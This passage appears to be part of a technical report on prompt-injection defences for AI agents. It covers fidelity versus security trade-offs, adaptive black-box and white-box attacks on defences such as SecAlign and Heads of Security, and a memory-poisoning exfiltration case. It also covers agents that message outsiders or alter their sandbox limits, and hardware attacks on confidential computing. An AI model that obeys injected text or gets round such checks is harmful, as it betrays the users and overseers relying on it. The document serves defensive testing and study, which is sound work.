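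The researchers wrote test cases in which these two responses look different. In one, the task is to list every university in a document, and the injected sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the sentence answers "California". A model that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The test has 1,168 cases, which involve counting, extracting names, translating and editing. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the injected sentence, and fidelity is the share in which the model did not ignore it.

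None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting did well on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5 per cent, but its security was only 47.8 per cent. With Meta-SecAlign's training, security rose to 99.3 per cent and fidelity fell to 71.0 per cent. The table shows how four defences affected the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, DefensiveTokens, adds a few optimised tokens to the prompt.

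| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Obeyed the sentence | Ignored it | Treated it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Segment embeddings | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

The rows don't add up to 100 per cent, because a model can obey a sentence while also treating it as data, and some answers fit none of the descriptions. The fidelity score therefore overstates how often a model treats the sentence as data. ASIDE's fidelity is 75.3 per cent because it ignored the sentence in 24.7 per cent of cases, but it treated the sentence as data in fewer than 40 per cent. The last column is a better guide to whether the user would get the right result.

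Meta-SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure, but they handle the sentence differently. In cases where the undefended model had obeyed it, Meta-SecAlign's model treated it as data 54.0 per cent of the time and ignored it 36.6 per cent of the time. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 26.8 and 60.3 per cent. This difference matters when choosing a defence for a translation service, but attack success rate alone doesn't measure it.

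Hermon and colleagues also ran 252 tests with agents that used tools. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never called the attacker's tool, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2 to 72.6 per cent. Meta-SecAlign's 70B model scored 98.0 per cent on security and 31.7 per cent on fidelity. These results are weaker evidence of a trade-off, because the undefended Llama models did worse on both measures than the three commercial models. But they show that a model can resist every attack in a test and still lose much of the information it needs.

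Further training can reduce the loss. The researchers trained the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign to prefer treating the sentence as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which they left out of the training, the rate at which the model ignored the sentence fell from 53.5 per cent to 16.8 per cent, while the rate at which it obeyed stayed around 1 per cent. The trade-off seems to come partly from how developers train their defences. However, the attacks were written in advance and did not adapt to the defence, so real attackers might do better against both versions.

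### When to drop suspicious text

Someone still has to decide what the assistant should do with a passage that might be an attack. Hermon and colleagues give a simple rule for a system that must either keep the passage or drop it. Let α be the probability that the passage is harmful, C_sec the cost of a successful attack and C_fid the cost of losing a genuine passage. The expected costs are

keeping the passage: α · C_sec

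dropping the passage: (1 − α) · C_fid

and dropping it is cheaper when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Suppose a successful attack on the mail assistant would cost £1,000 and losing a genuine sentence would cost £10. The threshold for dropping a passage is then a 10 / 1,010 chance that it is harmful, or about 1 per cent. Keeping a passage with a 5 per cent chance of being harmful has an expected cost of £50, while dropping it has an expected cost of £9.50, so it should be dropped. If the assistant can only write summaries and an attack would cost just £10, the threshold rises to 50 per cent and the same passage should stay in.

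The same model with the same defence can therefore be right for one user and wrong for another. In the formula, policy checks that block the most harmful actions reduce C_sec, so the assistant can keep more of what it reads. In practice, nobody knows α or the two costs precisely, and a system has more than two choices. For example, it could keep the passage but ask the user before acting on anything in it.

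The rule offers limited protection against false statements, because a system has to suspect a passage before it can estimate the risk. Hermon and colleagues found that models dropped injected text 28 to 30 per cent of the time when it contained obvious attack phrases, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions. A sentence giving a new address for invoices contains no such phrase, so a system may not suspect it.

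Higher fidelity can help a person who supplies false information. In the university test, the correct answer includes Stanford only because the attacker mentioned it. In the counting tasks, the correct total is one higher because of the attacker's sentence. This is the right way to measure whether a model reads all of its data, but an attacker who wanted to raise the total would have succeeded. The fidelity score measures whether the model uses the text, so a separate check has to establish whether the text is true.

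### How far the comparison holds

Memory attacks and false emails both show that a system can keep data from acting as instructions and still do what an attacker wants. Both exploit legitimate operations that depend on data, as when a server trusts a stored user ID or an assistant trusts an address in a message. An assessor who has confirmed that a model never follows instructions in untrusted text should still check which of the model's actions depend on that text.

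Code reuse and data-only attacks on memory need a bug that lets the attacker write where they have no permission. A stranger attacking an email assistant needs no such bug, because the stranger is allowed to send email and the assistant is supposed to read it. Apple could fix the bugs behind the M5 exploit without taking any feature away from its users, but stopping the assistant from using the contents of messages would remove the feature the user bought it for.

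False data also usually gives an attacker less reach than a memory bug. A memory bug can let an attacker change values anywhere in a program and sometimes perform any computation, while a false address can affect only the tasks that use it. If the user asks for a summary, the false address may mislead the reader but won't redirect an invoice. The danger grows when an agent chooses its next steps from what it has just read, because one false statement can then lead to several actions. A fixed plan limits those steps, but the address they use may still be false.

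## How to test a defence against attackers who know it

Hermon and colleagues measured security and fidelity with attacks they had written in advance, and most published tests of prompt injection defences work the same way. A fixed benchmark like this uses the same attacks on every model, so the test is easy to repeat and the results are easy to compare. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns how the defence works, tries something and changes it according to the result. A stranger who wants a document from the mail assistant has good reason to adapt, so a fixed benchmark leaves out the most important kind of attacker.

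Adaptive attackers differ in whether they have the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have them and can only send text and watch what the model does. That is still enough to train a second model to write attacks, by rewarding it for each success. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights, so they can calculate how a small change in the text would alter the model's response and use that to search for text that works. The stranger usually can't inspect the user's assistant directly, but if it runs on a model that anyone can download, the stranger can practise on a copy.

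### The same models under fixed and adaptive attacks

*Heads of Security*, published in October 2026, reports a very large difference between the two kinds of test. The researchers used InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides requests for harmful actions in the output of an agent's tools. For the adaptive test they used RL-Hammer, which needs no access to the target model's weights. They trained a small language model on 310 InjecAgent cases to rewrite the attacker's request, rewarding it whenever the target obeyed. They then tested its attacks on 100 cases not used in training. An attack counted as successful if the first tool the target called was the one the attacker wanted.

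The researchers trained several attackers, each against a different target, and tried all of them on every model. The table gives the most successful attacker's result.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, no defence | 0% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b with Heads of Security | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no defence | 16% | 99% |
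| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Heads of Security | 0% | 1% |

None of the fixed attacks succeeded against any of the three versions of gpt-oss-20b, so the results could not distinguish them. Chance does not explain these results. If a model resists 100 randomly chosen attacks, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on no more than about 3 per cent of similar attacks. The adaptive attacks were not similar, so a larger fixed benchmark would only have given a more precise measure of resistance to fixed attacks.

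The 10 per cent attack success rate for Heads of Security is probably too low. It came from an attacker trained against SecAlign, while the attacker trained against Heads of Security itself reached only 3 per cent. That attacker apparently had too few successes to learn from, because only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts succeeded. A tester who had used it alone would have overestimated the defence. The success rate also depends on how much gpt-oss-20b reasons before it acts. When the researchers reduced that reasoning, another attacker trained against Heads of Security succeeded 36 per cent of the time.

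Scoring rules can also make a defence look better than it is. SecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent on InjecAgent. The Heads of Security researchers reran the test in the same format and found that the SecAlign model gave unusable responses in 90 to 95 per cent of cases, mostly by repeating an earlier tool call. The scoring counted each one as a resisted attack. With a different prompt layout, attacks on the same model succeeded in 5 per cent of cases.

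### Attacks with access to the weights

For the white-box test, the researchers had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improve an existing attack program. It had access to the weights and the learned gates, and tested each of 50 versions on six practice cases against Heads of Security. The researchers then ran the selected version on 100 cases from AgentDojo and 100 from InjecAgent. For each case, the program searched for a 120-token string that would make the target model carry out the attacker's request.

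Heads of Security roughly tripled the computation the attack needed but did not prevent it. To succeed in half of the cases on AgentDojo, the attack needed about 6 × 10^16 arithmetic operations per case against Heads of Security, and 2.2 to 2.3 × 10^16 against the undefended model and SecAlign. On InjecAgent, it needed 3.0 × 10^16 against Heads of Security and 0.85 to 0.95 × 10^16 against the other two. With the full budget of 10^17 operations, the attack succeeded on InjecAgent 90 per cent of the time against Heads of Security, 95 per cent against the undefended model and 100 per cent against SecAlign. A modern data-centre GPU running at peak speed does 10^17 operations in about two minutes. Real searches take longer, but a threefold increase would not deter many attackers who had the weights.

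The program that GPT-5.6 Sol started from had succeeded against Heads of Security on only 2 per cent of the same InjecAgent cases, with the same budget. Some of the rise to 90 per cent came from general improvements to the program, since its success rate against the undefended model also rose, from 31 to 95 per cent. But a tester who had stopped at the original program would have concluded that Heads of Security almost completely resists white-box attacks.

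Attacking Llama-3.3-70B this way takes far more compute, so the researchers tried only 20 cases. The attack succeeded on 12 with no defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with Heads of Security. Both defences seem to help, but a difference of one case can't show which is better.

Keeping a model's weights secret only partly protects it, because attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another. The researchers trained attacks on versions of gpt-oss-20b and tried them, unchanged, on other companies' models. One set succeeded 91 per cent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and never on Claude Haiku 4.5. The result on Claude shows only that these attacks didn't carry over, since nobody had adapted them to Claude.

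### Who does the testing

The Heads of Security researchers were testing their own defence. Several had helped develop the white-box attack program, so they had the skill to attack the defence well, and they published the results that look worst for it. They acknowledge that no finite set of tests can prove a defence secure. But people who built a defence may stop looking for attacks sooner than people who want to break it, so an assessor should look for attacks by an outside group before relying on the 10 per cent figure.

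Outside groups have overturned many such results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. According to a summary by Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time, including Meta-SecAlign at 96 per cent, and human testers reached 100 per cent. Another group tested an optimised attack on two benchmarks. On the first, it succeeded nearly every time against StruQ and 88 per cent of the time against SecAlign. On the second, it succeeded against SecAlign 46 per cent of the time, so the results of adaptive attacks also depend on the tasks used.

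Detectors can fail as badly. Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. It missed 69 per cent of attacks on a different benchmark, and all of them after a very simple change to the attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers of external enforcement have also mostly relied on fixed benchmarks. They ran an adaptive test of Progent, which uses ordinary code to check each tool call against a policy. However, a language model writes that policy and can widen it as the agent works. The attack targeted this model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already approved.

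The researchers tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks and repeated the test three times. The fixed attack succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that a check in code is harder to get around than a trained response, but it is weak evidence. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, with no automatic search for better wording. Its gentler phrasing probably also made the agent less likely to obey, so the lower rate may be due to a worse attack.

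The averages also include a group of office tasks on which no attack succeeded, even without a defence. Without that group, the average attack success rate is about 39 per cent with no defence, 6 per cent with Progent and 4 per cent under the adaptive attack. The researchers, whose company builds tools of this kind, say the most important test has not yet been done. It would use an attack that needs only actions the policy allows, like the one in which the mail assistant copied a false invoice address from a stranger's message.

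### Measuring what the assistant can still do

An attack success rate means little without a measure of usefulness, because an assistant that never acts is perfectly secure. In an extreme example from *Heads of Security*, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against gpt-oss-20b with ASIDE, but it completed only about 10 per cent of the users' tasks, compared with 66 per cent for the undefended model when there was no attack. It had lost the ability to call tools. Inexperience is unlikely to explain this, since the research team included three people who had worked on ASIDE itself and tried several ways of adapting it to gpt-oss-20b. The result might still be different on another model.

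Other losses appear only in certain kinds of prompt, such as the common kind that puts a few solved examples before a question to show the model what is wanted. The table shows how the defences affected two sets of agent tasks without attacks and two tests that use such prompts: MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The researchers did not test ASIDE on Llama.

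| Test | No defence | SecAlign | ASIDE | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro, no examples | 72.0% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro, five examples | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Pro, no examples | 67.8% | 68.6% | – | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Pro, five examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | – | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K, one example | 93.7% | 2.0% | – | 93.2% |
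| Llama-3.3-70B, AgentDojo tasks | 53.7% | 67.0% | – | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AgentDyn tasks | 33.7% | 41.7% | – | 18.3% |

Adding a single example to the prompt took SecAlign's Llama model from solving nearly all the mathematics problems to solving almost none, because it often answered the example instead of the question. SecAlign's developers missed this because they put each example in its own turn of the conversation. On MMLU, an easier version of the multiple-choice test, the model scored 81.7 per cent with the examples in separate turns and 28.4 per cent with them all in one message.

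The model had similar trouble in conversations. In one, the user asked about Thai food and then requested a recipe for the dish named in the accompanying data, which was chocolate chip cookies. The model described how to make pad thai instead, and when the user asked an unrelated question, it continued with the recipe.

LLMail-Inject tests the mail assistant by having a model summarise emails while attackers try to make it send one. SecAlign raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 2.1 to 12.7 per cent. The model called tools in about 30 per cent of cases, although the user had asked only for a summary, and some of those calls used the attacker's address. But on gpt-oss-20b, SecAlign lowered the rate at moderate training settings. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one model will work on another.

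Heads of Security has drawbacks too. On AgentDyn, which covers shopping, programming and everyday errands, Llama completed little more than half as many tasks with the defence as without it. On gpt-oss-20b, the defence also reduced how often the model told the user about an injection, from 11.0 to 3.1 per cent. Silently ignoring an attack is safer than obeying it, but the user might want to know about the attempt.

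### Figures from frontier laboratories

AI companies now publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the 99.79 per cent partly measures resistance to a familiar attacker.

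Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a more independent evaluation with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent against Astra, a large improvement on the 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. But this was a fixed benchmark of attacks from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so attackers who could adapt to Astra might do better. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and Dziemian (2026) reports that every model failed at least once.

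Results for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, show how much the attacker matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 2.94 per cent in OpenAI's indirect tests. When the Heads of Security researchers trained an attacker against Luna, it succeeded 36 per cent of the time. The tasks were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the first would expect far fewer successful attacks than the trained attacker achieved.

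Results also vary with how a model is used. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. A developer building a mail assistant would therefore need results from tests on mail.

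### Repeated attempts

A stranger can send more than one email, so the chance that a single attempt fails is only a starting point. If a model resists each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − r^n

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives r as 97.13 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. For 25 attempts, the formula gives

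1 − 0.9713^25 ≈ 0.52

or about a 52 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The 97.13 per cent is unconfirmed, because Cross took it from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, where the result appears only as a chart. For Astra, whose 99.79 per cent is in the card's text, 25 attempts would give a chance of about 5 per cent, and an attacker would need about 330 attempts to have an even chance.

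These calculations show why a small failure rate can matter, but real attempts are rarely independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7 per cent success rate would rise to 38 per cent with ten attempts, which is fairly close to the reported result, and 99 per cent with a hundred, which is much too high.

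The most likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard scenarios. Suppose a model resists 97.13 per cent of attempts overall, but all its failures occur in one scenario out of ten, where 28.7 per cent of attempts succeed. After 25 attempts in each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in that one and failed in the other nine. The chance of success in a randomly chosen scenario is then about 10 per cent, not 52. This is little comfort to an assistant's owner, because an attacker who finds the weak scenario will use it.

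Adaptation has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, but an attacker who learns from failures will improve. The calculation can therefore be wrong in either direction, and only a test with repeated attempts can show what happens.

Willison describes a test that resembles the mail assistant's situation. People sent emails to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.05 per cent, far below the 17.8 per cent for the same model operating a computer. But many of the emails probably tried similar ideas, and they all had the same goal. Willison takes the result as a sign that training against injections is working, but still advises against using such agents where an attack could do irreversible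 damage.

### A test procedure

A test should begin with a written claim that it could disprove. For example, the claim could be that a stranger who can send up to 25 emails, and who doesn't have the model's weights, will get the assistant to send a document to an address the user hasn't approved less than 1 per cent of the time. "The assistant is secure against prompt injection" is too vague. The developer should also keep the model version, instructions, tools and reasoning setting fixed, since the reasoning setting alone made a large difference in the Heads of Security tests. If any of these changes, the old result no longer applies.

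The testers should then receive a full description of the defence, including how the developer trained it and what the policy allows. Attackers may eventually learn these details, and a defence that depends on keeping them secret will then fail without warning. The developer should also provide practice cases, keep the final cases hidden and have outsiders do the testing. Narisetty and colleagues suggest including automatic searches for effective wording, attempts to get false trust labels, persuasion aimed at the person who approves actions, and attempts to learn secrets through side channels. The testers should use both human and automated attackers, because GPT-Red did much better than people in OpenAI's tests, but people broke every defence in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

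Testers should also run every attack on the same assistant without the defence. If an attack fails there too, its failure against the defended assistant is not evidence that the defence works. When an attacker trained against the defence learns little, as happened with Heads of Security, testers should add attackers trained on similar models.

Testers should set the attacker's budget in advance, in attempts, computing power and working hours. It should match what a real attacker could use, including many attempts, since emails cost almost nothing to send. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the attacker succeeds in less than 1 per cent of cases, the assistant would have to resist the attacker in every one of about 300 independent cases, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Even then, the result would cover only attackers like those in the test.

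The testers should measure usefulness on the same assistant, with and without the defence and with and without attacks. The tasks should resemble the owner's real work, including long conversations, prompts with examples and messages whose contents the assistant has to use. The testers should count unusable responses and requests for the user's approval separately.

Finally, the report should give the measured success rate after 1, 10, 25 and 100 attempts, and not calculate the later figures from the first. OpenAI uses a strict version of this when it tests whether attackers can break a model's safety rules, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt in the budget. The report should also list results for each kind of task, since an average can hide one on which the assistant usually fails. It should carry a date and name the attacks that the testers tried, because new attacks may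 defeat a defence that resisted the earlier ones. Processor makers have had to revise their repairs for Spectre v2 repeatedly as researchers found new attacks.

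## What a threat model should assume

A threat model defines what an attacker can do, what the system must protect and what is out of scope. A test covers only the attackers included in that model, so two people can agree on every detail of an attack and still disagree about whether it broke the system. Plundervolt counted as a break of Intel's SGX only because SGX was meant to withstand an attacker who controlled the operating system. A similar disagreement arose in 2025 over cheap devices that defeat the encrypted memory of Intel and AMD servers. Both companies said the attacks were out of scope.

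### Devices in the memory slot

Confidential computing is for cloud customers who don't want to trust the cloud provider's software. The processor encrypts the customer's part of main memory and stops even the provider's operating system from reading it. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The processor also signs an attestation report, which lets customers check that their software is running on genuine protected hardware before they send it any secrets.

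The three attacks of 2025 all used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham built the one for Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. Flipping a switch makes it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt the encrypted memory or restore old contents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this works against SGX and SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory.

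*WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) describes how researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted cryptographic keys from SGX with WireTap, a passive attack that reads the traffic to DDR4 memory.

The same group then moved to DDR5, the memory used in the newest servers. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel. The researchers extracted a key that underlies attestation reports from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for software running without protection. They also passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA graphics card in another computer as their own, and used it against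 a service that hosts a language model. A customer would have received valid-looking proof that the model was running on protected hardware. They also took signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware, even though AMD's newest defence against this type of leak was on. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same root cause, deterministic encryption. While the key stays the same, identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext. If a memory location holds either "yes" or "no", an observer who has learned the ciphertext for each can read every later value without the key. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version protects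 up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how existing processors encrypt memory. Sakurai concludes that customers cannot realistically wait for a hardware fix.

### What changed in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that drops writes to DDR5 memory. The processor can check that the data it reads is properly encrypted, but not that it is current. If a protected program changed a permission from "yes" to "no" and the interposer dropped the write, the program would still read "yes". On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 interposers only observed traffic and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. This one runs at full speed and can be installed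 in minutes, though the attacker must also control the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

Two other attacks from 2026 use only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, so a report of up-to-date firmware on that chip can't be relied on. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP in which a hostile hypervisor (the program that manages virtual machines) can read and change a customer's memory or forge valid reports.

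Both attacks start from control of the host's software, not physical access, and SEV-SNP exists to protect customers from an attacker with that control. AMD published a security brief about the first stage of Shen and Qin's attack. It saw no need to act on the second stage, because that depended on the first, which exploited a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This may be a sensible way to organise repairs, but it doesn't help customers, who cannot tell a forged attestation report from a real one. Anyone who distrusts the host has little reason to trust a report from a Milan processor.

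### When a cloud customer can accept the exclusion

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier exclusion of such attacks. SecurityWeek reports that both companies had also said WireTap and Battering RAM were out of scope.

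Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address. Chuang and colleagues explain how both views can seem reasonable. The manufacturers designed their server products for data centres and left physical security to whoever runs the building, but many customers buy the products so that they don't have to trust that operator. Some blockchain networks go further and accept any machine that presents a valid attestation report, even one in a stranger's home.

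The exclusion is therefore acceptable to a customer who trusts the provider's staff and buildings, and wants protection from other customers or from intruders who break into the provider's software. But it is unacceptable to a customer who fears the provider itself, or a government that could order the provider to cooperate, because the manufacturers have excluded that customer's main attacker.

Even a customer who trusts the provider needs to know that the machine is in the provider's building. Ordinary attestation doesn't establish this, so an attacker could rent out a machine at home and claim it is in a guarded data centre. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running the machines sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The customer then compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation report, which added about 5 milliseconds in tests on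 Intel hardware. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers. None of these schemes can rule out that someone has opened the case since the provider registered the machine, and Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers inside the organisation.

The stranger who emails the mail assistant can't fit an interposer into its server, so the assistant's maker can leave interposers out of the threat model unless it promises users that the hosting company cannot read their mail. If the maker does promise this, it has to defend against people with physical access to the machine.

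### Assumptions about the attacker and the model

The mail assistant's maker should assume that the stranger knows the defence and can keep trying. Pirch and colleagues give their attackers full knowledge of an agent's source code and default settings, as is normal in research on operating systems. A stranger may not know how a particular user has configured the assistant, but that is weak protection, since attackers in the same tests extracted the system prompt from two of the four agents. Retrying also takes little effort, and adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences.

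The second assumption is that the model may receive a correct label and still obey the labelled text, as happened with ASIDE. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends assuming nothing about the model's behaviour, so that the security argument also covers a model with a hidden backdoor or goals of its own. The argument then holds even when developers replace the model, which they do often. Assuming nothing may seem too pessimistic about the best current models, but a robust model still helps, because it leaves fewer attacks for the other defences to stop.

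Untrusted data will also influence actions that the policy allows. For example, the assistant may copy a false invoice address from a message. Checks on authority don't remove this problem. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that text CXI lets through only as evidence can still influence a person or another agent later.

Some information will leak. Earlier examples involved the timing of shared caches, the size of encrypted messages and whether an email arrives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a hostile document planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. A mail assistant that displays images in its summaries could leak in the same way without calling the sending tool. An inbox also contains one-time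 login codes and password-reset links, which are short enough that even a slow leak could expose them. The simplest precaution is to keep those messages away from the assistant.

### Bugs in the software that enforces the rules

External enforcement depends on the quality of its code. Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents that run on a user's computer, with access to files, accounts and messages. OpenClaw, the best known, had accumulated more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. IronClaw is a rewrite that prioritizes security, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

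The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent, up to three times each. In 11 of them the attacker could exchange messages with the agent, and in the other five the attacker had written a malicious skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a new task. The researchers judged whether an attack had worked by monitoring what the agent did to the computer and the network, not by relying on its replies. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

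| Protection under attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

IronClaw and Nanobot were each vulnerable to seven attacks, but four of the attacks tested did not apply to IronClaw, mostly because it lacks the features they target, and one did not apply to Nanobot. Of the applicable attacks, 7 of 12 succeeded against IronClaw and 7 of 15 against Nanobot.

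Two attacks worked on all four agents. One read another user's data, and the other sent messages to people the agent should not have contacted. The second result matters most for the mail assistant, because these agents were built to answer whoever had written to them, yet they readily wrote to outsiders. Many of the faults were ordinary programming mistakes. For example, OpenClaw's security audit detected a dangerous command only when it was written in one particular layout. Sandboxing worked well where developers had applied it completely, as Nanobot's results show.

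The attackers in this study were either approved contacts or people who had written installed skills, so they started with more access than a stranger who only had an email address. The researchers used default settings and, for the main tests, one open model. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, though some needed rewording, and GPT-5.5 did not reveal another user's data within the budget. A better model can temporarily mask a missing check, but an attacker who finds the right wording will get past the model.

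Purpose-built gates seem to do better. Santos-Grueiro ran CXI on 400 coding tasks, and no unauthorised action got through. If the tasks were independent and typical, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent. The agent finished 231 tasks (58 per cent) safely, so a buyer should ask about lost work as well as blocked attacks. The test also assumed that the policy, the validators and the host software were correct, and the four agents failed because of faults in that kind of code.

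A correct gate can also enforce a bad rule. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the OWASP software security project, told a conference in June 2026 that lists of pre-approved commands had made some attacks easier because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in other cases an agent's output had changed the limits of its sandbox. The mail assistant should therefore be unable to edit its list of approved recipients.

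### When hardware faults belong in the model

Rowhammer and the processor leaks described earlier required the attacker to run code on the victim's machine, and interposers require someone to open it. An assessor can largely decide whether these attacks are in scope by asking who else runs programs on the server or its graphics card, and who can reach the server in person. If only trusted staff can do either, the attacks can stay out of scope. If the assistant shares a graphics card with other customers, the attacks that rely on running code belong in the threat model.

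The answers can change even when the assistant's code doesn't, for instance when its maker moves to a cheaper host. The threat model should name the hosting arrangement it assumes, so that a move prompts someone to review the model.

### Limiting the damage or strengthening the model

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. It compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. It advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, mainly through ordinary software that limits what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, it suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

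Fogel gives similar advice but puts more weight on monitoring that works as fast as the agents do. He also cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. A rule from Meta allows an agent no more than two of these in a session without human approval. An assistant that only summarises mail has the first two, and letting it send mail adds the third. Fogel warns that attacks have succeeded with only two of the three, so the rule limits harm without preventing it. For example, a malicious email could make the assistant leave a bank's warning out of its summary, which doesn't require sending anything.

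Researchers working on architectural separation have reason to expect more from the model. The no-execute bit was a valuable layer of defence even though attackers found ways around it. Only two years after the first proposals of this kind, the learned gates in *Heads of Security* stopped nearly all adaptive attacks on one model, although attackers with the weights could still get past them.

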